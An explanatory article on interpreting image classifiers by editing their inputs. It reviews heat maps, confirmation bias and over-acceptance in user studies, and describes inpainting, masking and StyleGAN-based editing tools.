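# Interpreting deep networks by editing their inputs and testing hypotheses

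## What does it mean to interpret a network by editing its inputs?

Interpreting a deep network by editing its inputs means changing something in an example, such as painting an object out of a photograph, and checking whether the network's prediction changes. The practice is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models intelligible to people. Most work in the field produces finished explanations for a person to read. With editing, the person must instead think of something the network might be responding to and devise a change that would reveal it. The approach also works on text and tables of data, but images have needed the most tools because, as Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, changing a picture realistically is considerably harder than swapping a name in a sentence.

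A deep network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, which training fits to examples. It needs interpreting because an engineer can print out every number and still have no idea why the network labelled a particular picture "sheep".

### Classifiers, scores and heat maps

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into classes. It takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue), so a picture 1,024 pixels square enters as a little over three million numbers. The output is much smaller, usually one number for each class, called a score. People read the score as the classifier's confidence in that class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

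Scoring scales vary between papers. *Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that lists the five highest-scoring classes under each photograph. Kirchler and colleagues work with two classes at a time and use a single score, f(x), that runs from −1 to 1. For their smile classifier, a score near 1 means a confident "smiling" and a score near −1 means a confident "not smiling". A prediction with a high score can still be wrong, and the score does not show why the network made that prediction.

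Heat maps are the most common attempt to explain a prediction. A heat map marks the image regions that a method rates as important to the prediction, often with warm colours laid over the photograph. GradCAM, a popular method of this kind, highlights the regions that contribute to the class the model predicted. For a sheep on a hillside, the map might highlight the animal's body. The viewer then knows where to look, but not whether the wool's colour, its texture or the animal's outline made the difference. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) likewise criticise all methods that rate parts of an input for showing users which regions are important but not why.

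A single heat map is a static explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a software toolkit for explaining models, defines this as one that "does not change in response to feedback from the consumer". An interactive explanation does respond to the user's actions, but only some of those actions are edits. An edit is a deliberate change to an input, made to see how the model's output responds. Panigrahi and colleagues gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Some had a slider that hid the less important parts, some had labels that appeared under the cursor, and others had drop-down menus that altered the bird itself, for example by turning a red wing blue. Only the menus edited the input. The slider and the labels controlled how much of a finished explanation was visible. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) describes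 another control, which lets users choose the patches of a picture that the classifier should attend to without changing the picture.

In the interactive approach discussed here, the user chooses the edit. A program can instead search for the smallest change that would flip a prediction and display the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. That explanation is as static as a heat map if the viewer did not choose the change and cannot try another. Users can also edit inputs other than images. In the experiments of *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), they could move a slider to make a defendant older or younger, or delete a word from a text, and see the new prediction.

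The usual argument for giving users this control is that nobody can predict what they will want to know. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that a refused mortgage applicant and an engineer debugging the system have different concerns, and that even an explanation suited to its audience will lead to follow-up questions. In one example of a follow-up, a user who has seen an explanation of an image's label removes the background and resubmits the image.

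### The testing loop

Kirchler and colleagues, who built a tool for editing pictures of faces and flowers, describe the work in three steps:

1. The user forms a hypothesis about what the model responds to.
2. The user makes an edit that expresses the hypothesis.
3. The user runs the model on the edited picture and reads the new score as support or refutation.

If x is the original picture and x′ the edited one, the user measures the change in the model's output, f(x′) − f(x). With a usable hypothesis, the user predicts beforehand whether the output will rise or fall and, ideally, by roughly how much. Each run of the model, on an original or an edited input, is a query, so the smallest test takes two queries.

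Suppose a phone's photo app gives a picture of a sheep on a hillside a "sheep" score of 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented). Every sheep the phone's owner has photographed was standing on grass, so she suspects that the app responds to the grass and hardly at all to the animal. To test this, she paints over the sheep with more grass and runs the app again. A score of 0.90 would support her suspicion, since the app would be giving a high sheep score to a picture with no sheep. Instead, the score drops to 0.05, which shows that grass alone is not enough for a high score, at least in this photograph.

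She then tries the reverse edit, keeping the sheep and replacing the hillside with sand, and gets 0.40. The two results count against both her original idea and the alternative that the app simply recognises sheep. The app may instead respond to woolly animals, and more strongly when they are on grass, which would fit both results. She can test that too, with a goat or with a sheep on snow, so the procedure is a loop. A heat map of the original photograph might have highlighted the sheep, the grass or both, but she would still have had to guess how removing either one would change the score.

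Kirchler and colleagues speak of verifying or falsifying a hypothesis. "Support" is safer than "verify", because the same score can be consistent with several hypotheses. For example, the sand may have changed the lighting as well as the ground. People seem to sense that a test should change one thing at a time. In the study by Panigrahi and colleagues, participants used menus to edit six parts of the bird, with two options for each part and 64 possible birds in total. In 61 of 72 trials, they made one edit at a time, restoring the original before the next. All of them had an academic or research affiliation, so the habit may be less common elsewhere.

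### Three meanings of confirmation bias

Advocates of the loop recommend it as a protection against confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, defines this as looking for or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes or expects, or the hypothesis one is considering. People usually do this without realising it, unlike a lawyer who builds a case on purpose, and they can do it even when they have nothing to gain from the answer. Nickerson notes that psychologists have used the term for "a variety of phenomena". Researchers who study explanations of AI models have broadened it further, and it now covers at least three different failings.

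One problem is biased reading, which means taking an ambiguous explanation as agreement with what one already thinks. Kirchler and colleagues warn that people easily find patterns in heat maps that do not reflect how the network decides. Researchers do this too; *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study of explanations for text models, reports that before the study began, its own research team had rated a heat map highly when it marked the words they would have marked themselves, and had felt frustrated when it did not.

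Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, looked for the effect at a public employment agency, where counsellors used an algorithm to help judge jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment. Some counsellors also saw the six features that had counted most in the algorithm's assessment. When several of those features matched the ones counsellors seemed to rely on, their confidence rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, relative to counsellors who saw no list, in the clearest comparison. The effect is modest, and the researchers had to infer the counsellors' beliefs from ratings they gave after seeing the algorithm's assessment.

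One-sided testing, by contrast, happens before there is any result to interpret. Nickerson recounts an experiment from the 1950s in which people had to discover a concept by asking about examples. If the concept is "small circle" and someone who guesses "small red circle" asks only about small red circles, every answer will be yes, and she will never learn that blue ones count too. The phone's owner would make the same mistake if she believed that grass triggers the label "sheep" and tried only grassy photographs. She would never discover that any open field triggers it, even one covered in snow.

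Such tests are positive tests, which examine cases where one's hypothesis predicts the effect. A positive test can still count against the hypothesis: one grassy photograph with a low sheep score would be evidence against "grass triggers sheep". But positive tests cannot expose a hypothesis that is correct about the cases it covers but too narrow. Nickerson explains this with a likelihood ratio, P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂), the probability of a result D if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. High scores on grassy pictures are about as probable under "any open field" as under "grass only", so the ratio is close to 1 and such pictures, however many there are, do almost nothing to decide between the two.

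Over-acceptance, finally, is accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) showed people a photograph of a bird with a model's prediction and an explanation, and asked whether they thought the prediction was correct. With GradCAM heat maps, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the term doesn't fit well, because participants had hardly any belief about the bird to confirm. The study hid the species names and used birds chosen because non-experts find them hard to tell apart. At most, participants expected the model to be right in general. The study also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so we don't know how much of the acceptance the explanations caused.

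Over-acceptance can require a person to abandon a belief. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the person switched. Someone who clings to a belief starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and doesn't switch. A stern warning about the model's errors might well reduce over-reliance but make people more likely to keep their wrong answers.

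Fixing one of these failings does not necessarily fix the others. Kim and colleagues tried to counter over-acceptance by showing people four predictions with their explanations side by side and asking which was correct. This makes people compare predictions, but it does not let them choose what to test. Editing lets users check their interpretation of a heat map against the model's behaviour. However, they still choose the edits, and they may keep accepting a model's mistakes even after learning a good deal about it. *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, a review of 37 papers, found that explanation techniques can reduce some cognitive biases and worsen others.

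### What the testing is for

People also want different things from an explanation. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) cites a list by Liao and Varshney that includes debugging a model, assessing what it can do, making informed decisions, contesting an outcome, and auditing for legal or ethical compliance. For interactive testing, it helps to distinguish between understanding the model, making good decisions with its help, and finding its faults, because researchers measure these goals in different ways.

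To measure understanding, a researcher can ask people to predict the model's output. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that this task is easier when the model behaves as people already expect, so a good result may owe more to their prior beliefs than to the explanation. For decisions, the natural measure is how often people reach the right answer. To test whether people can find faults, researchers need a model with known faults. They can create one with a planted bias, a dependence they build into the model so that they can check users' conclusions against the truth.

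An explanation that helps people work out what a model predicted may not help them find the right answer. Kim and colleagues showed participants GradCAM heat maps for a bird model and asked them to choose from four classes. When the model was wrong, participants identified the class it had predicted 53.6% of the time but the correct class only 26.4% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

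Kirchler and colleagues advocate interactive explanations but concede that confirmation bias may persist with them. The difference, they say, is that the user can test a hypothesis. A user may still never do so, or may test it only where it is bound to pass. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 studies that tested interactive explanations with human users, calls the evidence for their benefits unclear. The central question is whether interactive testing reduces confirmation bias or only makes reducing it possible, and the answer may differ for biased reading, one-sided testing and over-acceptance.

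## How can a fixed explanation strengthen a mistaken belief?

An accurate heat map can make a viewer more confident in a wrong idea. The map marks a region but gives no reason why it might matter, so the viewer has to think of one, and she will often choose the one she already had in mind. Nothing in the map can show her that this reason is wrong.

### Where, but not what

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) includes a map for a photograph that a network correctly labelled "train". The map highlights the lines below the train, and the researchers suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by the rails. They may be right, but the same region could light up if the network responded to any long parallel lines, or to gravel. A viewer who already suspects either the rails or the gravel will feel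 that the map confirms that suspicion, even if it is wrong.

The gap matters to anyone who wants to know what would change the prediction. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which explains a classifier by generating altered images, points out that a heat map can show which areas to alter but not how to alter them. According to the same paper, heat maps also work poorly for attributes that have no particular location, such as size and colour.

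Colour can affect a heat map because it is part of the network's input, but the map usually gives each location a single rating. A patch that matters because it is red therefore looks just like a patch that matters because it is round. Kirchler and colleagues call heat maps "color-blind" for this reason. With their smile classifier, the maps highlighted mainly the mouth, as most people would expect, and did not show that skin tone and make-up also shifted the score.

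Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether such maps help people predict a network's results. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw heat maps of those pictures. The group with maps predicted slightly better, with 60.7% correct compared with 55.1%, but felt no more confident.

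The maps also affected which features participants thought the network used. Of the features they named, 83.9% were ones that a heat map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps. For the horse pictures, people without maps mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may lead people to neglect features that a map cannot display. They did not establish which features the network used, so they cannot rule out that the legs, for example, deserved the extra attention.

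*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) includes an experiment in which the researchers knew approximately what mattered to the networks. The networks classified pictures that had captions in them, and relied far more on the picture than on the caption. The researchers showed 50 people heat maps from two of these networks and asked whether the picture or the caption was more important to each network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For one network, they wrongly judged the caption more important. They were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

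### Judging an explanation by whether it agrees

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* uses the term "explanation confirmation bias" for the habit of preferring heat maps that mark the words you would have marked yourself. The researchers had noticed this habit in themselves, and their experiment suggests that other people share it. Participants read a short passage, a question and an AI's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Some saw the words that a heat-map method had rated most important to the AI's answer. Others saw words that people in an earlier part of the study had highlighted to justify their own answers, but the researchers told everyone that the highlights came from the AI.

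Participants found the human highlights more helpful, even though these contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer. This preference was reasonable, because their job was to check the answer and people tend to highlight the sentence that settles it. A high rating therefore cannot show that an explanation describes the model. Participants also rated the human highlights as higher in quality than those from integrated gradients, one of the machine methods, but only when the AI's answer was correct. The researchers infer that people share an idea of which words should be marked and give lower ratings to maps that miss them, but they did not test this by asking participants beforehand which words they expected to see.

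An explanation that matches a person's views can also strengthen a belief about the world, rather than about the model. Suppose an employment counsellor sees that being over 56 raised a jobseeker's predicted risk of long-term unemployment. She learns from this that the algorithm uses age, but Wan and colleagues warn that she may read it as evidence that being over 56 causes unemployment. In their field experiment, seeing an explanation did not always raise counsellors' confidence. In some analyses, confidence was lower when the listed features had little in common with the counsellors' apparent beliefs, which the researchers attribute to greater uncertainty.

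People may also examine a familiar-looking explanation less carefully. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants recorded their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and in an exploratory analysis, their attention to the explanation depended on how surprising it was. If surprise makes people look closely, they will give the least scrutiny to explanations that fit their expectations, even those that need more.

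*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), however, tested for confirmation bias directly and found no strong evidence of it. The study examined mixed explanations, in which some of the information supported a participant's first decision and some opposed it. People who notice only the supporting part should revise their decisions less often, and hold them more confidently, than people who see other kinds of explanation. But participants tended to keep their first decision whichever explanation they saw, so some of what looks like confirmation bias in readers of explanations may be ordinary reluctance to change one's mind.

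### Predicting a model that behaves as expected

Prior beliefs can also mislead the researchers who evaluate explanations. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* takes its central idea, belief bias, from the psychology of reasoning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by how believable it is and neglect its logic. For example, people are more likely to reject a valid argument concluding that no birds can fly than an argument of the same form concluding that no cats can fly.

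The bias affects evaluations that ask people to predict a model's output. If the model is usually right, participants can do well by giving the answer they believe is right, without learning anything about the model.

To make this strategy fail, the researchers compared two language models that answered questions by picking words from a Wikipedia passage. One was good at the task, and the other was trained to follow the silly rule of answering with the first appearance in the passage of the question's last word. The 123 participants marked the words they expected a model to choose and then saw what it chose. Some saw no explanations, while others saw highlights from one of two heat-map methods. Plain gradients rate a word by how strongly a tiny change to it would affect the output. Integrated gradients add up such effects along a path from a blank input to the real one.

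Participants predicted 84% of the good model's answers with integrated gradients, 79% with plain gradients and 45% without highlights. For the rule-following model, they predicted 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with plain gradients. Most evaluations use only a good model, which here would have led researchers to choose integrated gradients, the method that was worse at revealing unexpected behaviour.

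A second experiment asked people to choose the better of two models by looking at their highlights. They picked the good model over the rule-following one 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then replaced the rule-following model with a mediocre one, whose mistakes were less bizarre. Success with plain gradients was still 85%, but with integrated gradients it fell to 52%, about the same as guessing.

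These results also show that fixed explanations can correct a mistaken belief. Participants without highlights predicted only 16% of the rule-following model's answers. Nearly half the time they marked the correct answer instead, even though they kept seeing that the model chose something else. With highlights, many people avoided this mistake. The highlights probably helped partly because the explanations were for text, where a highlighted word shows both what the model used and where it was. A highlighted patch of a photograph leaves several possibilities for what the model used.

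But the correction had limits. When the researchers added distracting sentences that misled the good model but not people, participants shown plain gradients marked the correct answer 60% of the time and the model's answer 49% of the time.

### Accepting wrong predictions

Kim and colleagues carried out the largest of these experiments with images. HIVE comprised 19 separate studies with 50 online participants each, 950 in all, and compared four kinds of explanation:

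- GradCAM produces a heat map for an existing classifier.
- BagNet is a classifier that scores small patches of the picture and adds up the scores, so its heat map shows the evidence it actually used.
- ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with prototypes, which are patches from its training photographs, and shows the matches.
- ProtoTree uses prototypes too, but arranges the comparisons as a series of yes-or-no decisions.

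In the agreement task, participants judged one prediction at a time. The table gives the share they believed.

| Explanation | Pictures | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | Varied objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
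| BagNet | Varied objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants believed more than half of the incorrect predictions with every method. The gap between the two columns matters just as much, because an explanation that helps people catch errors should make it large. It ranges from 19.6 percentage points for ProtoPNet to 1.6 for BagNet on varied objects.

In the distinction task, participants had to pick the correct prediction out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the bird model was right, they picked the correct class 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When it was wrong and users most needed help, GradCAM users did little better than guessing and BagNet users reached 32.0%. Accuracy on the varied objects was also lower when the model was wrong, falling from 51.2% to 30.0% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 26.0% with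 BagNet.

These figures measure over-acceptance, which is different from misreading a map. Someone might correctly understand from a heat map that the network relied on a bird's beak, and still accept the wrong species because she doesn't know what the right species' beak looks like. Another person might misread the map and accept a prediction that happens to be correct. Kim and colleagues also checked whether participants were more confident when a GradCAM map located the object well, and found almost no correlation.

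The results for the prototype methods come closer to showing a misunderstanding. Participants rated how similar the matched patches looked, and for ProtoTree their ratings barely correlated with the model's own similarity scores (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A person who sees two matched patches will naturally assume she knows how they are alike, and she may well be wrong.

Kim and colleagues deliberately left out a comparison group without explanations because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had nothing to judge by. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* did include such a group, and the explanations made no significant difference. Participants judged the AI's answers correctly 79% of the time without highlights, 81% with highlights from integrated gradients and 72% with the human highlights. Across all the conditions, including those with written explanations,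 they accepted 48% of the wrong answers. People evidently accept many wrong answers even without an explanation.

In that study, participants who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.38). The AI was wrong half the time, so distrust was bound to help. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites another experiment with a similar result. When the model was wrong, people did best under the conditions they trusted and preferred least. According to the experiment's write-up, people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and attend less to its content.

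Other recent studies found that explanations raised trust. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who marked brief arousals in sleep recordings rated their trust in an AI at 7.3 on average without explanations and 8.8 with them, slightly above the 8.4 they gave their own manual work. One of them wrote that the explanations "were the confirmation for me". The researchers concluded that at least one participant, who performed poorly, had misplaced trust in the system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to visual explanations increased both trust and the feeling of understanding. Such text gives a reason, which a heat map does not, but feeling that one understands the reason does not show that it is true.

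That feeling of understanding can weaken when people find out how they did. In HIVE, participants' ratings of their own understanding averaged 3.8 after the task (3 meant fair and 4 meant good) and dropped to 3.5 once they saw their results. They still valued the explanations, and wanted a model without any to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones before they would switch to it.

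### Maps that do not depend on the network

A heat map can also be wrong about the region itself, and a viewer cannot tell by looking. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, made this problem widely known. The researchers replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed much the same even after the researchers had randomized the network's later layers. These maps still traced the outlines of objects, which is what many viewers would hope to see.

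In a companion test, the researchers trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which left no real connection between picture and label to learn. Some methods again produced maps that looked sensible.

The experiment gave researchers a reason to distrust a heat map's appearance, though it did not discredit all heat maps. Kirchler and colleagues cite it, along with several 2019 studies, when they write that many methods often do no better than rating features at random. Their own comparison deserves some caution because the four methods they compare with their interactive tool include both of those that failed in 2018, so part of the difference may come from weak competitors.

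A map unrelated to the model can be worse than no explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in a picture, which the researchers computed without reference to the classifier. This group predicted the decisions less well than people who saw no explanation.

Researchers still ask viewers whether they find a map convincing. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A map that only traced the object could score well on both questions.

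### Faults that heat maps have exposed

Heat maps have nevertheless uncovered real faults. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used them to discover that a classifier was recognising horses partly by the copyright notices that appeared in many of the horse photographs. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around him. A classifier with this fault can do well on pictures from the same collection but fail on horses without a notice. Although Kirchler and colleagues criticise heat maps, they accept that the maps are useful in such situations.

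The copyright notice was a favourable case because its location was enough to reveal the fault. Nobody expects a line of text to help identify a horse, so the viewer can tell something is wrong without knowing which feature of the text matters. A classifier that recognised horses by their brown coats would be much harder to catch, because its heat maps would highlight the animal's body and most viewers would accept that as correct.

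The location was similarly revealing in an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a classifier on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without it. Participants trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations of its predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues, who describe the experiment, doubt that the result extends to harder cases, since the classifier had only two classes and an obvious bias.

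Finding a fault this way also depends on which pictures people inspect. Each heat map explains one prediction, so someone who inspected only pictures of horses without a copyright notice would see nothing wrong. People can examine only a limited number of maps, and Alqaraawi and colleagues found very little research on how to choose them.

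## How do the systems built for this purpose work, and what did they show?

The tools differ mainly in how they produce the edited picture. Taking an object out of a photograph leaves a hole, which the software fills with plausible scenery, a blank patch, or part of a newly generated picture. The method also limits which hypotheses a user can test. With a tool that only removes things, she could test whether a horse classifier needs the copyright notice, but not whether it would respond to the same notice on a photograph of a cow.

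### Painting objects out of a photograph

The tool that Cabrera and colleagues built runs in a web browser and uses inpainting, which fills a region of a picture so that it blends in with its surroundings. A test has four steps:

1. The user opens a photograph and sees its five highest-scoring classes.
2. She paints over the object she wants to remove.
3. An inpainting algorithm fills the painted region.
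4. The classifier runs on the new picture, and she compares the new scores with the old ones.

She can choose between two inpainting algorithms. Telea's algorithm, from 2004, works inwards from the edge of the hole and estimates each missing pixel from the known pixels nearby:

I(p) = Σ w(p,q) [I(q) + ∇I(q) · (p − q)] / Σ w(p,q)

Here p is the missing pixel, each q is a known neighbour, I is the colour value, and ∇I(q) is the rate at which the picture changes at q. The weight w is larger for neighbours that are closer or better aligned with the edge of the hole. So if a sky gets darker towards the top, the filled part gets darker too. The algorithm is fast, but it blurs texture, so it fills a large hole in a lawn with a smear of green.

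PatchMatch instead copies texture from the rest of the picture. It looks for small patches that fit the surroundings of the hole, starting from random guesses and spreading the good ones to neighbouring patches. The results usually look better, but Cabrera and colleagues had to run PatchMatch on a separate server, while Telea's algorithm runs entirely in the browser.

The classifiers are SqueezeNet and MobileNet, which are small enough to respond almost immediately on an ordinary computer. Speed matters because a user who waits a minute for each answer will ask fewer questions. SqueezeNet is about as accurate as AlexNet, a network from 2012, but has a fiftieth as many parameters. The findings apply to small networks from the period of SqueezeNet and MobileNet, and a larger or newer network might not make the same mistakes.

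Existing programs could already remove parts of a picture automatically, either by sliding a grey square across it or by dividing it into patches of similar pixels and searching for the patches that mattered most. Cabrera and colleagues objected that these regions might not correspond to anything meaningful. A person can instead select an exact object, such as the masts of a boat in their main example.

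The photograph in that example shows cars driving past boats moored at a dock, and the classifier's top class is correctly "dock". When the user paints out the masts and the algorithm replaces them with sky, the top class changes to "ocean liner". Cabrera and colleagues count this as a failure, since the picture still shows a dock. The mistake makes some sense, because masts are a good sign that the vessels are small sailing boats and not liners. The classifier may have been using the masts in this way, although the filled-in sky could also have contributed. In another of their examples, the user removed a person from a picture of a water bottle and the top class became "concert".

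Their other main example shows the opposite result. A baseball player wearing a glove is throwing a ball towards a base, and the top two classes are "baseball" and "ballplayer". The user replaces the ball, the glove and the base with brown dirt. The scores shift, but the classifier still recognises a baseball player. Cabrera and colleagues call this "impressive resilience", which is fair for "ballplayer", since a man without a glove can still be one. But "baseball" in the standard list of classes means the ball itself, so a high score for it after the ball has gone would be an error. Users therefore need to decide the right answer for the edited picture before judging the classifier's response.

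A more recent experiment suggests why a prediction can stay the same after such obvious clues are removed. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), researchers replaced the pixels that showed particular concepts, such as the sea and the freight in pictures of ships. The models still gave 96% of the edited pictures their original class. The researchers found that the removed concepts were still present in the embedding, the list of numbers a model computes from a picture before it chooses a class. The models had apparently inferred them from the rest of the scene. The same thing may have happened with the ballplayer, whose uniform and pose suggest baseball even without the equipment. If so, the unchanged prediction shows that the classifier did not need the glove's pixels, but not that gloves play no part in how it recognises ballplayers.

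### Covering what should not matter

*Interaction as Explanation* (Yun, 2024) reverses the user's task. In its web-based prototype, the user paints over everything she thinks does not affect the classification. The software masks those areas, without trying to fill them realistically, and sends the picture to ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. If she is right, the class should stay the same and its score should change little. She can then paint over more of the picture or erase some of the paint, and try again.

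By covering the background, the user predicts that it is irrelevant, and a large drop in the score is evidence against that prediction. Covering everything except the masts would test whether they are enough for the classifier to recognize the image, whereas removing only the masts tests whether the classifier needs them.

Yun tried the procedure on five photographs, with two masks for each. The table shows what each mask left visible and the resulting top class, with its score on a scale from 0 to 1.

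| Photograph | Visible under first mask | Result | Visible under second mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | The dog | Golden retriever, 0.49 | The dog's face | Labrador retriever, 0.83 |
| Soccer ball | The ball | Soccer ball, 0.94 | The ball and the leg touching it | Soccer ball, 0.86 |
| Coffee mug | The mug | Coffee mug, 0.74 | The mug without its handle | Pill bottle, 0.44 |
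| Bakery | The shelves | Tobacco shop, 0.08 | The shelves, a person and some of the interior | Bakery, 0.46 |
| Cinema | The screen and stage | Spotlight, 0.14 | The screen, the stage and some seats | Cinema, 0.32 |

The prototype displays only the top class and its score, so when an edit changes the top class, the scores before and after belong to different classes and the difference between them is meaningless. However, the scores of all the classes add up to 1, so the displayed score limits how high the others can be. With only the dog's face visible, "Labrador retriever" scored 0.83, so "golden retriever" scored at most 0.17, down from 0.49. Covering the handle of the mug lowered "coffee mug" from 0.74 to no more than 0.44, since it must have scored below "pill bottle". Restoring the person and part of the interior raised "bakery" from at most 0.08 to 0.46, and restoring some seats raised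 "cinema" from at most 0.14 to 0.32. These comparisons would have been much easier if the prototype had displayed the original class's score after every edit.

Hiding the background lowered the score for the golden retriever but raised it for the mug, compared with the original photographs. The classifier did not recognise either place from its most typical part alone, which was the shelves for the bakery and the screen and stage for the cinema. Yun concludes that both the main object and its surroundings can influence the classifier. One mug is not enough to establish that the classifier generally recognises mugs by their handles, though the result seems to support this. It is also unclear whether the missing handle or the unnatural shape of the mask caused the change.

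### Editing a face through its latent code

Neither painting tool can make a face older or change the colour of a flower while leaving its shape alone. Kirchler and colleagues made such edits possible with StyleGAN2, a generator developed by researchers at Nvidia. It learned to produce realistic pictures by competing with a second network, which tried to tell them apart from real photographs. A generator of this kind turns a latent code into a picture in stages:

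1. It starts from a list of 512 numbers, usually chosen at random.
2. A small network converts them into another list of 512 numbers, called a style.
3. A larger network begins with a fixed grid of four by four cells and repeatedly doubles its size, adding detail as it goes.
4. At each layer, the style controls how strongly the network applies its various filters, and so determines what appears in the picture.

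The standard version for faces produces pictures 1,024 pixels square, and the style enters it at 18 points. Normally all 18 receive the same style, but they can receive different ones. If wᵢ is the style at point i and G is the larger network, the picture is x = G(w₁, …, w₁₈).

Early layers work on a coarse grid and mostly determine the pose and the general shape of the face. Middle layers affect smaller facial features, and late layers mainly affect colour and fine texture. An edit can therefore combine two faces. Suppose face A has style a and face B has style b. The picture

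x′ = G(a₁, …, a₈, b₉, …, b₁₈)

has roughly the pose and features of A with the colouring of B. If the mouth has kept its expression and the smile score has changed, something about the colouring probably caused it. The layers do not separate features perfectly, though, so the user still has to look for other changes.

To edit a real photograph, a system first needs a latent code that reproduces it. Finding that code is called inversion. A program can start with an initial code, compare the resulting picture with the photograph, and adjust the code until the two look alike. An encoder, a network trained for this purpose, can instead estimate the code in one pass. Adjustment is slower but often produces a closer match. With either method, the reproduction differs slightly from the photograph, which may affect the classifier's output. It is therefore safer to compare the output for the edited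 picture with the output for the unedited reproduction, f(G(w′)) − f(G(w)), so that errors in the reproduction are not mistaken for effects of the edit.

In the study by Kirchler and colleagues, a change of skin tone or make-up that shifted the smile classifier's score on one face could have no effect on another and the opposite effect on a third. The statement "make-up raises the smile score" would be just as misleading as "the classifier looks at the mouth" if it held for only some people. An average can also hide these differences. If an edit raises the score by 0.4 on one face and lowers it by 0.4 on another (invented numbers), its average effect is zero, even though the classifier responded strongly both times.

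This variation is the researchers' main argument for interactivity. They think simple stories about vision models are dangerous because the models' decision boundaries, which separate inputs that receive different predictions, are highly complex. A static explanation covers one picture, but a user with an editing tool can try the same change on as many faces as she likes, if she thinks to do so. If she stopped after one face, she would also come away with a simple story, and would probably believe it more firmly because she had tested it.

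Kirchler and colleagues also carried out case studies with classifiers for age, perceived gender and flowers. Gender is called "perceived" here because the labels record how a person looks to someone else, which may not match the person's actual gender. A user might test whether a perceived-gender classifier relies on make-up or on the shape of the face by changing one and keeping the other. With flowers, the user can change the colour of the petals and keep their shape. This requires a different generator, because one trained on faces cannot produce flowers, and that makes the method hard to extend to new subjects.

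### Demonstrations without participants

All three systems can produce informative edits, but none of these papers tested whether the systems improve users' understanding. The researchers chose the pictures, and no study participants used the tools to form and test beliefs about a model. Yun acknowledges this and calls a user study essential. He also tested only one classifier, and he designed the second mask for each picture after seeing the result of the first.

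Cabrera and colleagues selected their examples to show "surprising results", which makes it hard to generalise from them. They did not report how many edits they tried before the prediction changed from dock to ocean liner. The example shows that removing masts can change the prediction, but not how often small edits do so. It also does not show that the tool was necessary, because no comparison group studied the same classifier with heat maps or with no explanation.

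The painting examples also had no known correct answers, because SqueezeNet, MobileNet and ResNet-50 learned from ordinary photographs and nobody knew in advance what they relied on. Yun concludes that the handle matters for classifying a coffee mug, but there is nothing independent to check this against. Testing a classifier with a planted bias would have provided a known answer.

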